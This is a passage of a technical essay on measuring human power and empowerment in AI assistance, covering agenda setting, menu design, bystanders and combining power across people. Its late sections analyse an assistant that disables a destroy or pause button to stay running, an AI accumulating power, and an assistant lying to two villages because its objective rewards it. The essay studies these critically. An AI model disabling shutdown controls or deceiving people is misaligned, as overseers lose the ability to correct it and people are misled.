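| Person names any outcome and the assistant carries it out | 10 | 0 |

In the third row the two capacities add up to almost 12 bits, although the outcome has only 10. They aren't shares of a fixed total, because each calculation holds the other party's behaviour fixed.

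### Take it or leave it

Economists and political scientists call control over the menu "agenda setting". *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a public body, such as a school board, that alone can propose a budget to voters. The voters can only accept or reject the proposal. If they reject it, a fallback budget set by law applies.

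Suppose the fallback is 2 million dollars, a typical voter's ideal is 5 million and the board's ideal is 10 million. The voter accepts any budget at least as close to 5 million as the fallback is, so the board proposes 8 million, the most it can get approved. The veto works perfectly and has a capacity of 1 bit. It keeps the board from imposing 10 million, but the voter ends up 3 million away from their ideal, no better off than with the fallback, and the board takes the entire gain from the agreement.

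The outcome depends heavily on the fallback.

| Fallback (millions) | Resulting budget (millions) | Distance from the voter's ideal (millions) | Voter's capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, no larger budget would pass, so the board proposes nothing and the voter has nothing to decide. That is the best result for the voter and the only one with zero capacity. Voters can also be better off if the board may spend some money without asking them, a result Romer and Rosenthal call seemingly paradoxical. With a fallback of zero, the board can get 10 million by threatening to close the schools. If it could spend 4 million without a vote, its threat would be weaker and it would get only 6 million.

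Romer and Rosenthal assume that the proposer can't change the fallback. In Oregon, for example, the law tied the budget that a school district could adopt without a vote to its 1916 spending. An AI agent may be able to change the fallback. If a coding agent rewrites half of a program before it asks for approval, a rejection leaves the user with a half-rewritten program, so the user will accept a worse proposal than they would have at the start. The choice between accepting and rejecting gives the user 1 bit of capacity in both cases.

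The proposer's advantage also depends on knowing what the voter wants. Suppose the board thinks the voter's ideal is equally likely to be 4 or 5 million, and it wants the largest average budget. With a fallback of 2 million, the voter accepts up to 6 million if the ideal is 4 million and up to 8 million if it is 5 million. A proposal of 6 million always passes, while one of 8 million passes half the time and yields 5 million on average, including the fallback. The board therefore proposes 6 million, and a voter whose ideal is 5 million ends up 1 million away from it, instead of the 3 million that would result if the board knew the ideal. The board's uncertainty protects this voter. An assistant that learns a user's preferences in detail removes that protection without changing the user's capacity.

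These results come from a very simple model. Rosenthal (2012) wrote in *The Setter Model* that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979), a follow-up, covers uncertain turnout and a proposer who can exploit a sequence of elections.

*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) proves that several rounds of voting often don't protect people who think ahead. In the paper's model, a chair makes proposals over a fixed number of rounds and can adapt each one to the votes so far. Given enough rounds, the chair always gets their favourite policy if the situation is "manipulable", meaning that for any other policy, there is an alternative that both the chair and a majority prefer.

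One of their examples has three voters and four policies. The chair likes W best, then X, then Y, then Z.

| Voter | Order of preference |
|---|---|
| First | Z, W, X, Y |
| Second | X, Y, Z, W |
| Third | Y, Z, W, X |

The policy in force is Z. The chair proposes Y, then X, then W, and a majority approves every proposal. The group ends up with W, although all three voters prefer Z. This happens even though the voters look ahead. In the first round, the first and third voters approve Y because they foresee that rejecting it would eventually lead to X, and both prefer W to X.

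This trap works on groups, such as a team that votes on an agent's proposals, because it depends on majority preferences that run in a circle. A single person with consistent preferences doesn't have that problem. A unanimity rule would also have prevented it here, because the first voter would have blocked any move away from Z. Ali and colleagues add that the chair needs a deadline. Earlier research found that a chair has much less power when the group can reopen the question indefinitely, so a chair gains by inventing a reason to stop. People who supervise an AI agent should therefore be wary when it presents a decision as urgent.

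### As many options as possible

An assistant that maximises a person's channel capacity has no preferred outcome of its own to promote, but it can still build bad menus. For example, it may make them too long, because each option with a distinct result adds capacity.

Heitzig and Potham derive their shorter menu, about 19 options for $\beta = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$, from individual power. If each of $k$ options fulfils a different goal, the person picks the right one with probability

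$$C(k) = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + k - 1}$$

and their individual power is

$$I(k) = \log_2 k + \zeta \log_2 e^{\beta} - \zeta \log_2\left(e^{\beta} + k - 1\right)$$

Another option raises the first term and lowers the last. At the best size the two effects cancel, so the derivative with respect to $k$ is zero:

$$\frac{1}{k} = \frac{\zeta}{e^{\beta} + k - 1} \quad\Rightarrow\quad k = \frac{e^{\beta} - 1}{\zeta - 1}$$

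The result depends on both parameters:

| Person's reliability $\beta$ | Preference for reliability $\zeta$ | Best number of options | Chance of the right pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 73% |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 60% |
| 3 | 2 | 19 | 53% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 38 | 35% |
| 3 | 3 | 10 | 69% |

At the best menu size, a reliable person's chance of picking the right option approaches $(\zeta - 1)/\zeta$. With $\zeta = 2$, the assistant keeps adding options until even a reliable person picks the wrong one almost half the time.

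The result is also very sensitive to $\beta$, which the assistant has to estimate. If it assumes $\beta = 2$ for someone whose true value is 3, it offers them 6 options instead of 19. An assistant with a low opinion of people's judgement can therefore justify giving them much less choice.

The formula describes a flat list, but grouping the options can increase a person's individual power more than shortening the list does. With $\beta = 3$, a person finds what they want in a flat list of 55 options 27% of the time. Suppose the assistant sorts the same options into 11 categories of five. Once in the right category, the person picks correctly 83% of the time. They find the right category 55% of the time if they value it by that 83% chance of success, so they succeed 46% of the time overall. Their individual power is 3.5 bits, compared with 2.0 for the flat list of 55 and 2.4 for the best flat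 menu, which has 19 options.

Individual power counts all goals equally, so any 19 of the 1,024 outcomes score the same as any other 19. Whoever builds the menu still has to choose which 19 to include.

### Control over things that don't matter

An assistant that maximises capacity can also fill the menu with irrelevant choices. In the example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a board of seven useless switches gave a person 9 bits of empowerment over three steps, while an assistant that let them reach any of four goals gave them 3.70 bits.

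The example isn't a coincidence of those numbers. The person starts in a central hub with $N$ rooms around it, and each room fulfils one goal. Next to them is a board with $m$ switches. The robot can make either the doors or the switches work, but not both. Over $T$ steps the two capacities are

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{switches}} = T\log_2(m+1), \qquad \mathcal{E}_{\text{doors}} = \log_2(NT+1)$$

A person can flip switches at every step, so the first capacity grows in proportion to the time available. Entering a room settles the matter, so the only other thing that can vary is when they enter, and the second capacity grows slowly. One more switch than there are rooms is always enough for the board to win. With four rooms and five switches, the results are:

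| Steps | Working switches (bits) | Working doors (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.58 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 3.70 |
| 10 | 25.85 | 5.36 |

These capacities count the whole course of events, but counting only the final state doesn't solve the problem. In the original example with seven switches and three steps, the person can leave the board in 64 positions, which gives 6 bits, or reach five final locations, which gives 2.32 bits.

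People could use the switches to signal what they want, which is a possible defense of the measure. But Ruiz-Serra and colleagues answer that with four equally likely goals, such signals could convey at most 2 of the 9 bits. The robot in this example also keeps the doors blocked whatever the switches show.

### A rewired interface

Suppose a photo app has two buttons, "keep" and "delete", and a programmer accidentally swaps their functions. Each button still has a reliable and distinct result, so the capacity remains 1 bit. But people who follow the labels delete every photo they meant to keep.

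Goal revelation also doesn't measure whether the person gets what they want. In an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a working interface fulfils either of two goals 90% of the time and otherwise ends in a failure that looks the same for both, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If the interface is rewired so that each goal produces the other's result, goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap can identify the goal just as well. But the person's chance of getting what they want falls from 90% to zero.

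More goals mean more ways to get the wiring wrong. Four buttons can be connected one-to-one to four results in 24 ways, all with a capacity of 2 bits. Only one of these connects every button to the right result, and nine connect none correctly. Training an assistant only on capacity does not favor the correct wiring over the others.

Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, had already described this problem for keyboards. Scrambling the keys leaves the information from each key press to the typed character unchanged, but makes typing much harder. They wanted to train interfaces for people who control a device with eye movements or gestures, without asking what those people are trying to do. Their remedy adds a second quantity to the score. If $s$ is the state the user sees, $x$ is their command and $s'$ is the next state, the score is

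$$I(s;x) + I(x;s' \mid s) = H(x) - H(x \mid s, s')$$

The first term measures how closely the user's commands follow what they see. It rests on the assumption that people give noisier commands when an interface is unintuitive, because they get confused or try out different commands.

Reddy and colleagues first tested the score on recordings from earlier studies, which covered about 540,000 time steps of people typing, steering simulated robots and playing games. The score predicted how well people did in four of five settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.43. They then asked 12 people to steer a cursor with a mouse whose direction was rotated, while a program adjusted the angle to raise the score. In less than 30 minutes, the program found rotations that let people reach their targets much faster than random ones did. The rank correlation between score and performance was 0.87.

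For some of these users, however, the program settled on a rotation of 180 degrees, so the cursor moved in the opposite direction from the mouse. People find this easy to learn, and it did little harm to users who had time to practise. A reversed control would matter more in the photo app, where the first mistake deletes a photo. The remedy favours interfaces that people can use consistently, which can include interfaces they consistently use wrongly.

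The formula also has a weakness in the case that motivated it. On a keyboard where each key types a different character, the character reveals which key the user pressed. $H(x \mid s, s')$ is then zero, and the score equals $H(x)$, the variety of keys pressed. A confused typist who hits keys at random scores at least as high as a skilled one. The penalty for noise works only if different commands can have the same result, as often happens with eye movements, where many slightly different signals select the same button. The rotated mouse is more like the keyboard, so success there may be partly due to users getting stuck at the edge of the screen, where many commands have no effect, or to the approximate way the program estimated the score.

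Another problem appeared in recordings of people playing the spacecraft game Lunar Lander with an assistant. The assistant prevented crashes by ignoring many of the player's commands, which reduced the player's influence on the next moment but increased it later. The original score ranked this help below no help. Reddy and colleagues corrected the ranking by measuring influence on the end of the game, but this requires the designer to know in advance whether users want to control the next moment or the final result. The researchers call this requirement the main limit on how generally the method applies.

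Individual power detects rewiring more directly. When the functions of "keep" and "delete" are swapped, a person who follows the labels sees their chance of attaining either goal fall to zero. This requires no assumption about noisy commands, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out, but it does require a model of how people pursue a particular goal, including how quickly they would notice the swap and adapt.

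### Confirmation and commitment

An assistant that maximises capacity also has no reason to ask for confirmation or to tell people what their actions will do.

How often an assistant should ask depends on how often the person makes mistakes. In Heitzig and Potham's model, the person gives one of two commands and then has to confirm it some number of times. Each time, they choose the wrong answer with probability $\epsilon$. If the answers don't all agree, the process starts again. If $k$ is the total number of answers required, the person's capability for getting what they want is

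$$C = \frac{\gamma^k (1-\epsilon)^k}{1 - \gamma^k\left(1 - (1-\epsilon)^k - \epsilon^k\right)}$$

where $\gamma$ discounts for delay. The numerator describes success in the first round, and the denominator accounts for the rounds that start again. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the best number of confirmations depends on the error rate as follows.

| Error rate | Best number of confirmations | Capability without confirmation | Capability with the best number |
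|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| 20% | 2 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 30% | 2 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| 48% | 1 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

The best number of confirmations rises with the error rate and then falls again, because a person who is wrong almost half of the time also often fails to confirm a correct command. If the action is irreversible, confirmation also lets the person keep the power to decide for longer. The assistant eventually obeys, because otherwise the person couldn't attain either goal.

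Commitments also help people by telling them what each option will do. Suppose a machine has three unlabelled buttons that make coffee, tea and soup. Its capacity is $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits, and adding labels doesn't change that, because capacity is calculated for the best possible use of the buttons. But for a first-time user who wants tea, labels raise the chance of getting it from one in three to certain.

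A label is a promise about what the assistant will do. Heitzig and Potham prove that, under certain conditions, an assistant that maximises their measure should make such promises. The person has to be fully rational and treat any action the assistant hasn't ruled out as possible. The assistant then does best to commit to the policy it would have followed anyway, because knowing that policy helps people plan. An earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), modelled people as expecting the worst action the assistant hadn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham didn't consider this realistic, but chose it because it rewards the assistant for making commitments.

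Binding oneself in advance can hurt the other side. The school board gets its power from making a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the chair gets it from a fixed deadline. An assistant gives the person more control by promising how it will respond to commands, but takes control away if it promises to make no further offers.

### Judging the menu by its goals

Individual power corrects several of these faults because it measures what people could achieve with a menu. Heitzig and Potham apply it to a robot with a limited number of buttons, which it can label with different behaviors. The robot looks for the set of behaviors that serves the widest range of goals. Since checking every set would take too long, they suggest a method similar to sorting points into clusters. The robot assigns each goal to the button that serves it best, improves each button's behavior for the goals assigned to it,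 and repeats.

For example, a heater might have four buttons. A person may want any whole-number temperature from 13 to 24 degrees, and is satisfied if the room is within one degree of that temperature.

| Temperatures on the buttons | Goals served | Capacity (bits) | Individual power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 21, 22, 23 | 6 of 12 | 2.00 | 2.58 |
| 14, 17, 20, 23 | 12 of 12 | 2.00 | 3.58 |

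Capacity is the same for both menus, but individual power favours the one that serves everybody.

In their 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham trained a robot on a small grid where a locked door stood between a simulated person and their goal. The robot's objective used individual power, with every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This shows the objective can produce useful help without the robot guessing the person's goal, but the environment was tiny and little could go wrong in it.

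Individual power doesn't prevent agenda setting, however. In the school budget example, the voter can bring about a budget of either 2 or 8 million. If each possible budget is a goal, their individual power is 1 bit, and it would still be 1 bit if the board had proposed the voter's ideal of 5 million. The measure ignores which goal the person has, so it doesn't reflect whether the menu leaves out the option they want. It is higher for menus that serve more goals, which helps most when the menu has room for nearly all of them.

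A robot that could influence the list of goals would also have a reason to add trivial ones. With four real goals, all attainable, a person has 2 bits of individual power. If the list also contained 60 trivial goals, such as particular brightness levels for a lamp, and the person could attain these too, the figure would rise to 6 bits without any improvement in their life. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues confirm that a robot can game the choice of goals, and they announce a companion manuscript on this failure and "an architectural repair", but they don't describe how either would work.

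Heitzig and Potham recognise that a separate list of goals invites mistakes and manipulation. They suggest as an alternative treating every possible continuation of events in the world model as a goal. Nobody can then pad the list, but the measure counts the useless switches again. Without discounting, their formula for this version gives about 9.2 bits for the board with seven switches and 4 bits for the working doors, if reaching a room ends the episode. Someone still has to decide that only the rooms matter.

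### A way around the menu

Another remedy is to let people ask for something that isn't on the menu. If a travel assistant shows four flights but will also book any of the other 1,020 on request, the person's capacity is 10 bits instead of 2.

Such an option can help even if nobody uses it. Suppose the voter in the school budget example could put their own proposal on the ballot, but found the effort as bad as a budget 1 million away from their ideal. They would then reject anything outside 4 to 6 million, so the board would propose 6 million instead of 8. If the effort were as bad as being 3 million away, the board could propose 8 million again. The protection depends on how easy the option is to use, but capacity is the same whether the option is a form hidden behind five screens or a text box next to the menu.

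The assistant also has to interpret what people type. If it matches every request to the nearest of its four listed flights, the text box adds no capacity. A tester can check this by asking for things that aren't on the menu and seeing whether the results differ. The tester also has to check that each result matches the request, because a text box, like a button, can be rewired to produce the wrong result.

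Even a perfect text box is little help to people who don't know what to ask for. Someone who has never heard of the night train won't type it in, and people often learn what exists from a menu. Whoever writes the menu therefore keeps some influence, even over people who are free to ignore it.

### Would the menu have been different?

A direct test of a menu is whether it would have changed if the person had wanted something else. If an assistant shows the same four hotels to a user who asks for quiet and to one who asks for nightlife, their wishes evidently did not affect the selection.

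But a menu that responds to people's wishes isn't necessarily good. When the fallback is 2 million, the school board adapts its proposal to the voter's ideal to exploit that ideal.

| Voter's ideal (millions) | Proposal by the board (millions) | Proposal by a faithful assistant (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |

Both columns change whenever the voter's ideal changes. If the three ideals are equally likely, either proposal carries the full 1.58 bits about what the voter wants. But the faithful assistant always proposes the voter's ideal and the board never does, so the test also has to measure whether people get what they asked for.

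The test also doesn't suit designs like Heitzig and Potham's assistant, which is designed not to form beliefs about a person's current goal. It would offer two people in the same situation the same menu, even if they wanted different things. A better test for such an assistant is how many people would find what they want on its menu.

For assistants that do respond to individual wishes, developers could run the same task with simulated users who differ only in their goals. They could also ask a sample of real users what they are looking for before showing them any options, because people who have seen the menu may describe their wishes in terms of what it contained.

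## More than one person, and the AI system's own power

The calculations so far measure one person's control over their surroundings. But people also make decisions together, and an assistant that helps one person can hinder another. Individual scores are a poor guide in both cases because each person's capacity depends on what everyone else does.

### Votes and shared switches

Suppose three people decide by majority vote whether to buy a building, and two of them vote at random. If the third votes yes, the motion passes 75% of the time, since it fails only when both of the others vote no. If the third votes no, it passes 25% of the time. That voter's capacity is $1 - h(0.25) = 0.19$ bits, where $h(x)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $x$. Each of the three has this capacity when the other two vote at random, so their individual capacities add up to 0.57 bits. But if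 they act together, they can pass or reject the motion for certain, so their joint capacity is 1 bit.

| Voters | Capacity of each (bits) | Sum (bits) | Joint capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.044 | 0.49 | 1 |
| 101 | 0.0046 | 0.46 | 1 |
| 1,000,001 | 0.00000046 | 0.46 | 1 |

The sum of individual empowerment can also be too high. If three people each have a switch that toggles the same lamp, each person has 1 bit of empowerment when the other two leave their switches alone. The sum is 3 bits, but the lamp has only two states, so the three together can have at most 1 bit. If the other two flip their switches at random, each person has 0 bits.

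*Voting power* (2010) distinguishes a voter's "control" from their "informativeness", which a single score would blur together. Control is the average uncertainty about the result that remains once everyone else has voted, and informativeness is the average uncertainty that disappears when only this voter has voted. In the three-person vote, the other two split half of the time and leave the decision to the third, so control is 0.5 bits, while informativeness is 0.19 bits. Both can be calculated from how people actually vote, including their tendency to vote in blocs. For example, if two of the three always vote the same way, the third has no control.

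Researchers who work with groups of artificial agents have made similar choices. Shah and colleagues treat everyone else's actions as noise in each agent's channel. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of behaviours in which no agent could raise its own capacity by changing its behaviour alone. Three people who vote at random are in such an equilibrium. Van der Heiden, Salge and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, instead treat the group as one agent and measure the capacity from everybody's actions $\boldsymbol{a}$ to the next state:

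$$\mathcal{E}^J(s_t) = \max_{\boldsymbol{\omega}} I(\boldsymbol{a}_t;\, s_{t+1} \mid s_t)$$

The maximum is over joint policies $\boldsymbol{\omega}$, so it assumes the group can coordinate perfectly. The group's capacity is therefore at least as high as any member's own. But a million strangers get the same 1 bit as a committee of three, even though the committee can easily reach an agreement and the strangers may have no way to.

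### Influence over a whole society

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose control of its institutions without any AI system seizing it. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote, buy things and go on strike, and partly because these institutions need workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems take over this work, people lose the influence that comes from being needed, and their votes, purchases and strikes have less effect. The paper compares the result to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to respond less to what they want.

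They don't expect one institution to rescue another. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and distributes the money, people keep an income but come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Elections could continue while politicians turn to AI systems for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios like this one assume uninterrupted technological progress and leave out how society shapes that progress. The objection concerns how likely the scenario is, but finding out whether it was happening would still require a way to measure it. Kulveit and colleagues list estimating human disempowerment among the most important tasks, and warn that many of the systems in question have no external reference point. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) likewise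 calls for a formal framework that defines gradual disempowerment, because people might not notice small losses of control until they had already ceded their authority.

Channel capacity could be part of such a framework. Suppose an election decides between two parties with different programmes. The voters' joint capacity over who takes office is 1 bit. If the government then carries out the winner's programme 90% of the time and the loser's otherwise, the voters' capacity over policy is 0.53 bits. If it carries out the winner's programme only 60% of the time, their capacity falls to 0.03 bits. The ballot is the same in both cases, so the measurement has to include what the government does.

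The power to strike, like a veto, counts towards channel capacity even if nobody uses it. Bus drivers who could stop a city's buses by striking have 1 bit of control over whether the buses run, which falls to 0 bits once software drives the buses.

To measure this for a society, researchers would need to choose the outcomes that matter and keep the same list from year to year. They would have to model what would happen if large numbers of people acted differently, which nobody can test by experiment. They would also have to decide how much coordination it is realistic to assume. Assuming perfect coordination would hide one of the dangers Kulveit and colleagues describe, that AI could make it harder for people to organise.

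A rising empowerment figure could also be misleading. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for cases where people remain rich but direct a shrinking share of the economy. A shopper who can choose among 2,000 products instead of 1,000 has gained one bit of empowerment, even if most investment now goes to things no person asked for. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with language models, describes how small changes could add up. If teams of people and AI systems work more efficiently than people alone, but their work expresses different values, they could displace the people whose values the work used to express.

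### Bystanders

The same conflict can arise in a single room. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, studied what happens to a bystander when an assistant raises the empowerment of someone else, the user. In their revised analysis, an assistant with policy $\pi_A$ disempowers the bystander if

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A) > 0$$

Here $J_B$ is the bystander's effective empowerment, summed over time with later steps weighted less, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy of a reference assistant. Whether the trained assistant counts as disempowering the bystander can depend on which reference is used. If a bystander has 3 bits with an idle assistant, 2 bits with one that moves at random and 2.5 bits with the trained one, the trained assistant disempowers them compared with the idle assistant but empowers them compared with the random one.

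Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about trade-off actions, which raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's. If the trained assistant takes such actions more often than the reference assistant, and the harm from the extra actions exceeds any benefit the bystander gets from the assistant's other behaviour, the bystander ends up disempowered. For example, if two extra trade-off actions each lower the bystander's empowerment by 0.3 bits, and the other benefits are at most 0.4 bits, the bystander loses at least 0.2 bits. The theorem mostly just adds up gains and losses. It doesn't prove that an assistant will choose such actions, so the experiments tested that separately.

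The experiments used small grids with walls, movable boxes and simulated people who walked to their goals by the shortest route. The two people didn't compete, since both could stand on the same goal square and each earned a reward independently. In one grid, the user started in a corner behind a box, and the bystander had to pass through a narrow hallway. The assistant pushed the box into the hallway, which freed the user but trapped the bystander. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside.

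Yang and colleagues varied what the assistant could do:

- It could push and pull boxes next to it.
- It could only push them, so some changes were permanent.
- It had no body and could move any box from a distance.
- It could move any box and also freeze the bystander for four steps.

The bystander lost empowerment in every version of the example grid. In the last version, the assistant learned to freeze the bystander more and more often during training, though its objective did not include the bystander. The result was the same whether the assistant maximised an estimate of the user's effective empowerment, AvE's variance proxy, or either of two measures of choice from Franzmeyer and colleagues.

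These four grids were designed by hand. Yang and colleagues then moved the goals around in the hallway grid and found disempowerment in 106 of 110 versions. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where the assistant couldn't block it with the box.

The rates mentioned earlier, which ranged from 27 to 96% depending on the assistant's objective and abilities, come from the revised study's randomly generated grids. They tended to be higher for assistants that pursued the user's goal, perhaps because an assistant with a single goal has no reason to keep other routes open.

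These percentages don't predict how often a robot in a hospital would harm a patient while helping a nurse. The program that generated the grids always started the user in a spot where boxes could trap them and kept the other boxes out of the bystander's way, so the bystander usually had some empowerment to lose. The estimate of empowerment was also crude. It measured how much a person's first move affected where they ended up if everyone then moved at random.

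One remedy is to include the bystander in the objective. Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of both people's effective empowerment. They call this sum joint empowerment, although it differs from the capacity of a group acting together. Of the 106 grids with disempowerment, this assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and had no significant effect in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward than with an assistant trained to help only them. The assistant also needs information about what every bystander can do, which becomes harder to get as the number of people grows.

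*When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) describes extensions of empowerment that let an assistant empower one person without harming another. The motivating case is caregiving, where a helper may want to support someone's general independence while relatives and other carers share the home. The grid results are compatible with this, but they show that an assistant that avoids harming the bystander can end up helping the user less.

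### Adding up power across people

A plain sum lets an assistant take 2 bits from one person to give 3 to another. Heitzig and Potham wanted to make such trades harder. They combine people's individual power, which is based on how likely they are to attain many possible goals, with the formula

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where $I_h$ is the individual power of person $h$. The parameter $\xi$ (xi) is greater than zero and sets how much extra weight the least powerful people get. Heitzig and Potham prove that this formula follows from a list of axioms. One requires that moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one must raise the total. Another requires that adding someone with unlimited power must leave it unchanged.

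The hallway shows the effect. The figures are invented, with $\xi = 1$.

| What the assistant does | User (bits) | Bystander (bits) | Sum | $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.68 |
| Steps aside | 3 | 3 | 6 | 2.00 |
| Pushes the box partly into the hallway | 6 | 1 | 7 | 0.96 |
| Seals the hallway with the box | 8 | 0 | 8 | −0.01 |

An assistant that maximises the sum seals the hallway. One that maximises $P$ steps aside.

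Heitzig and Potham also prove that, under the formula, if $k$ is at most $2^{\xi} - 1$, no gain by $k$ other people who start with 1 bit each can make up for one person's fall from 1 bit to 0. With $\xi = 1$, this protects a person against the gains of only one other. If two others each gain more than 1 bit, the total rises even though the first person has fallen to 0. Protection against the gains of a million others requires a $\xi$ of about 20, which would make the assistant give almost no weight to anyone except the least powerful person.

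The formula gives a stranger result for the three people deciding whether to buy a building. Suppose their only two possible goals are passing the motion and defeating it, and $\zeta$, the preference for reliability, is 2.

| Who decides | Individual power of the three (bits) | $P$ |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.17, 0.17, 0.17 | −1.42 |
| The assistant, which always says yes | 0, 0, 0 | −1.58 |
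| One of the three | 1, −1, −1 | −2.17 |
| A coin | −1, −1, −1 | −2.58 |

Majority voting ranks first, as most people would want. But a decision that no person can influence ranks second, above one made by a single member of the group. This is because individual power penalises unpredictability, and that member's choice is as unpredictable as a coin toss to the other two. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a measure of power should track "steering, not luck". Individual power doesn't meet this condition, because its scores differ between the second and fourth rows even though nobody has any control in either.

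Heitzig and Potham mention that one could also count the collective power of every group of people. If the sum includes all seven possible groups in this example, majority voting leads by more, but the assistant's fixed answer still scores higher than the single decider.

The formula also takes the number of people as given. Each additional person with finite power lowers $P$, so $P$ can't be used to compare a small population with a large one. Heitzig and Potham expect such comparisons to raise problems of population ethics. They also suggest a more limited use, in which an assistant serves one person but may not take actions expected to reduce everyone's combined power in the long run. That would suit the example of the user and the bystander better than asking the assistant to serve both.

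### Pausing and destroying the assistant

An assistant that raises human power has an indirect reason to keep itself running. If a person can attain more goals with its help, switching it off reduces their power. But being able to switch it off gives the person a choice they wouldn't otherwise have.

Heitzig and Potham analyse this conflict using an example with one person and two buttons. The person has $y$ bits of power while the assistant runs and $x$ bits without it. A working pause button adds 1 bit, because the person can decide whether the assistant runs, and a working destroy button adds another. The assistant can disable either button. In the assistant's model, the person pauses it with probability $p$ at each step and destroys it with probability $q$.

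Their result is that for most values, the assistant will disable the destroy button and leave the pause button working. A pause costs the person the assistant's help for a while, whereas destruction costs them that help forever. If the help is worth $d = y - x$ bits and $\gamma$ is the weight on the next step, they find that the assistant tolerates the pause button when approximately

$$\gamma p d < 1$$

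so that the expected loss of help is smaller than the 1 bit gained.

The proof contains a mistake that affects this condition. In Heitzig and Potham's objective, a moment when one person has $I$ bits of power contributes $-2^{-\xi\eta I}$, where $\eta$ (eta) sets how strongly the assistant avoids periods of low power. With $\xi\eta = 1$, each further bit lost counts twice as much as the one before. The proof instead uses $-I^{-\xi\eta}$, which makes all lost bits count about equally when power is high. With the objective as defined, the condition becomes $\gamma p(2^d - 1) < 1$. The table shows the highest probability of a pause that the assistant would tolerate, with $\gamma = 0.99$.

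| Value of the assistant's help (bits) | Condition in the proof | Objective as defined |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | any |
| 2 | 51% | 34% |
| 5 | 20% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% |

The general pattern still holds after the correction, but the assistant's tolerance for being paused shrinks much faster as it becomes more useful. Ten bits of help lets a person attain about a thousand times as many goals. An assistant that valued its help this highly would disable the pause button if it expected to be paused more than once in a thousand steps. An assistant that wrongly believed it was this useful would do the same.

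The AI system would be stricter about the destroy button. If its help is worth 2 bits and it expects a pause in 1% of steps, it leaves the destroy button working only if it expects the person to press that button less than about once in 1,300 steps.

The model also leaves out the main reason to have such buttons, which is to let someone pause an assistant that has started to do damage. In the model, the assistant always provides real help, and the person presses the buttons at fixed rates, whether or not anything is wrong. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the assistant could plan for a small chance that it will stop working or start to reduce human power. This would give it a reason to limit people's dependence on it, but they don't work out what it would do with the buttons.

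### Power gained by the assistant

Heitzig and Potham offer their other predictions about the assistant's behaviour as conjectures, without formal analysis. One is that an assistant might gain more power than the people it helps. They imagine a robot that does research and shares everything it finds, though people can understand only some of it.

Suppose people and the robot can each produce 16 outcomes at first, which is 4 bits. After the research, people can produce 32 outcomes and the robot 1,024, so human power has risen by 1 bit and the robot's by 6. The objective has no term for the robot's power, so this counts as a success. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether such a gain is a problem when human power rises too. The gain is harmless only while the robot keeps pursuing the objective, which depends on a model of people and their goals that could be wrong.

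Monitoring the balance would require a separate measure for the AI system. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* proposes measuring a person's power by what they can still secure, and an AI adviser's power by how far it could move the world from the course the person would otherwise have taken. The adviser's ability to cause damage counts in full. The adviser has no power if its messages have no effect, and as much power as a system that acts directly if the person always follows its advice. An assistant that can only talk may therefore have a great deal of power, and it gains more as people come to trust it.

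### Misleading people about each other

The second conjecture is that an assistant might mislead people about each other. What people can achieve often depends on what they expect others to do, and accurate expectations can leave everyone worse off.

For example, two villages might share a lake. If both fish lightly, the stock recovers and each village has 3 bits of power. If both fish heavily, each has 1 bit. If only one fishes heavily, it has 2 bits and the other has 0. Each village therefore does best to copy what it expects the other to do. At present, each expects the other to fish heavily, so both do.

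An assistant could tell each village that the other has decided to fish lightly. This is false when the assistant says it, but if both villages believe it, both will fish lightly and it will come true. With $\xi = 1$, $P$ rises from 0 to 2 bits. An honest assistant could try to arrange an agreement instead, but the objective scores an agreement higher only if it leads to more power, so the assistant has a reason to lie if talks might fail and the lie would work.

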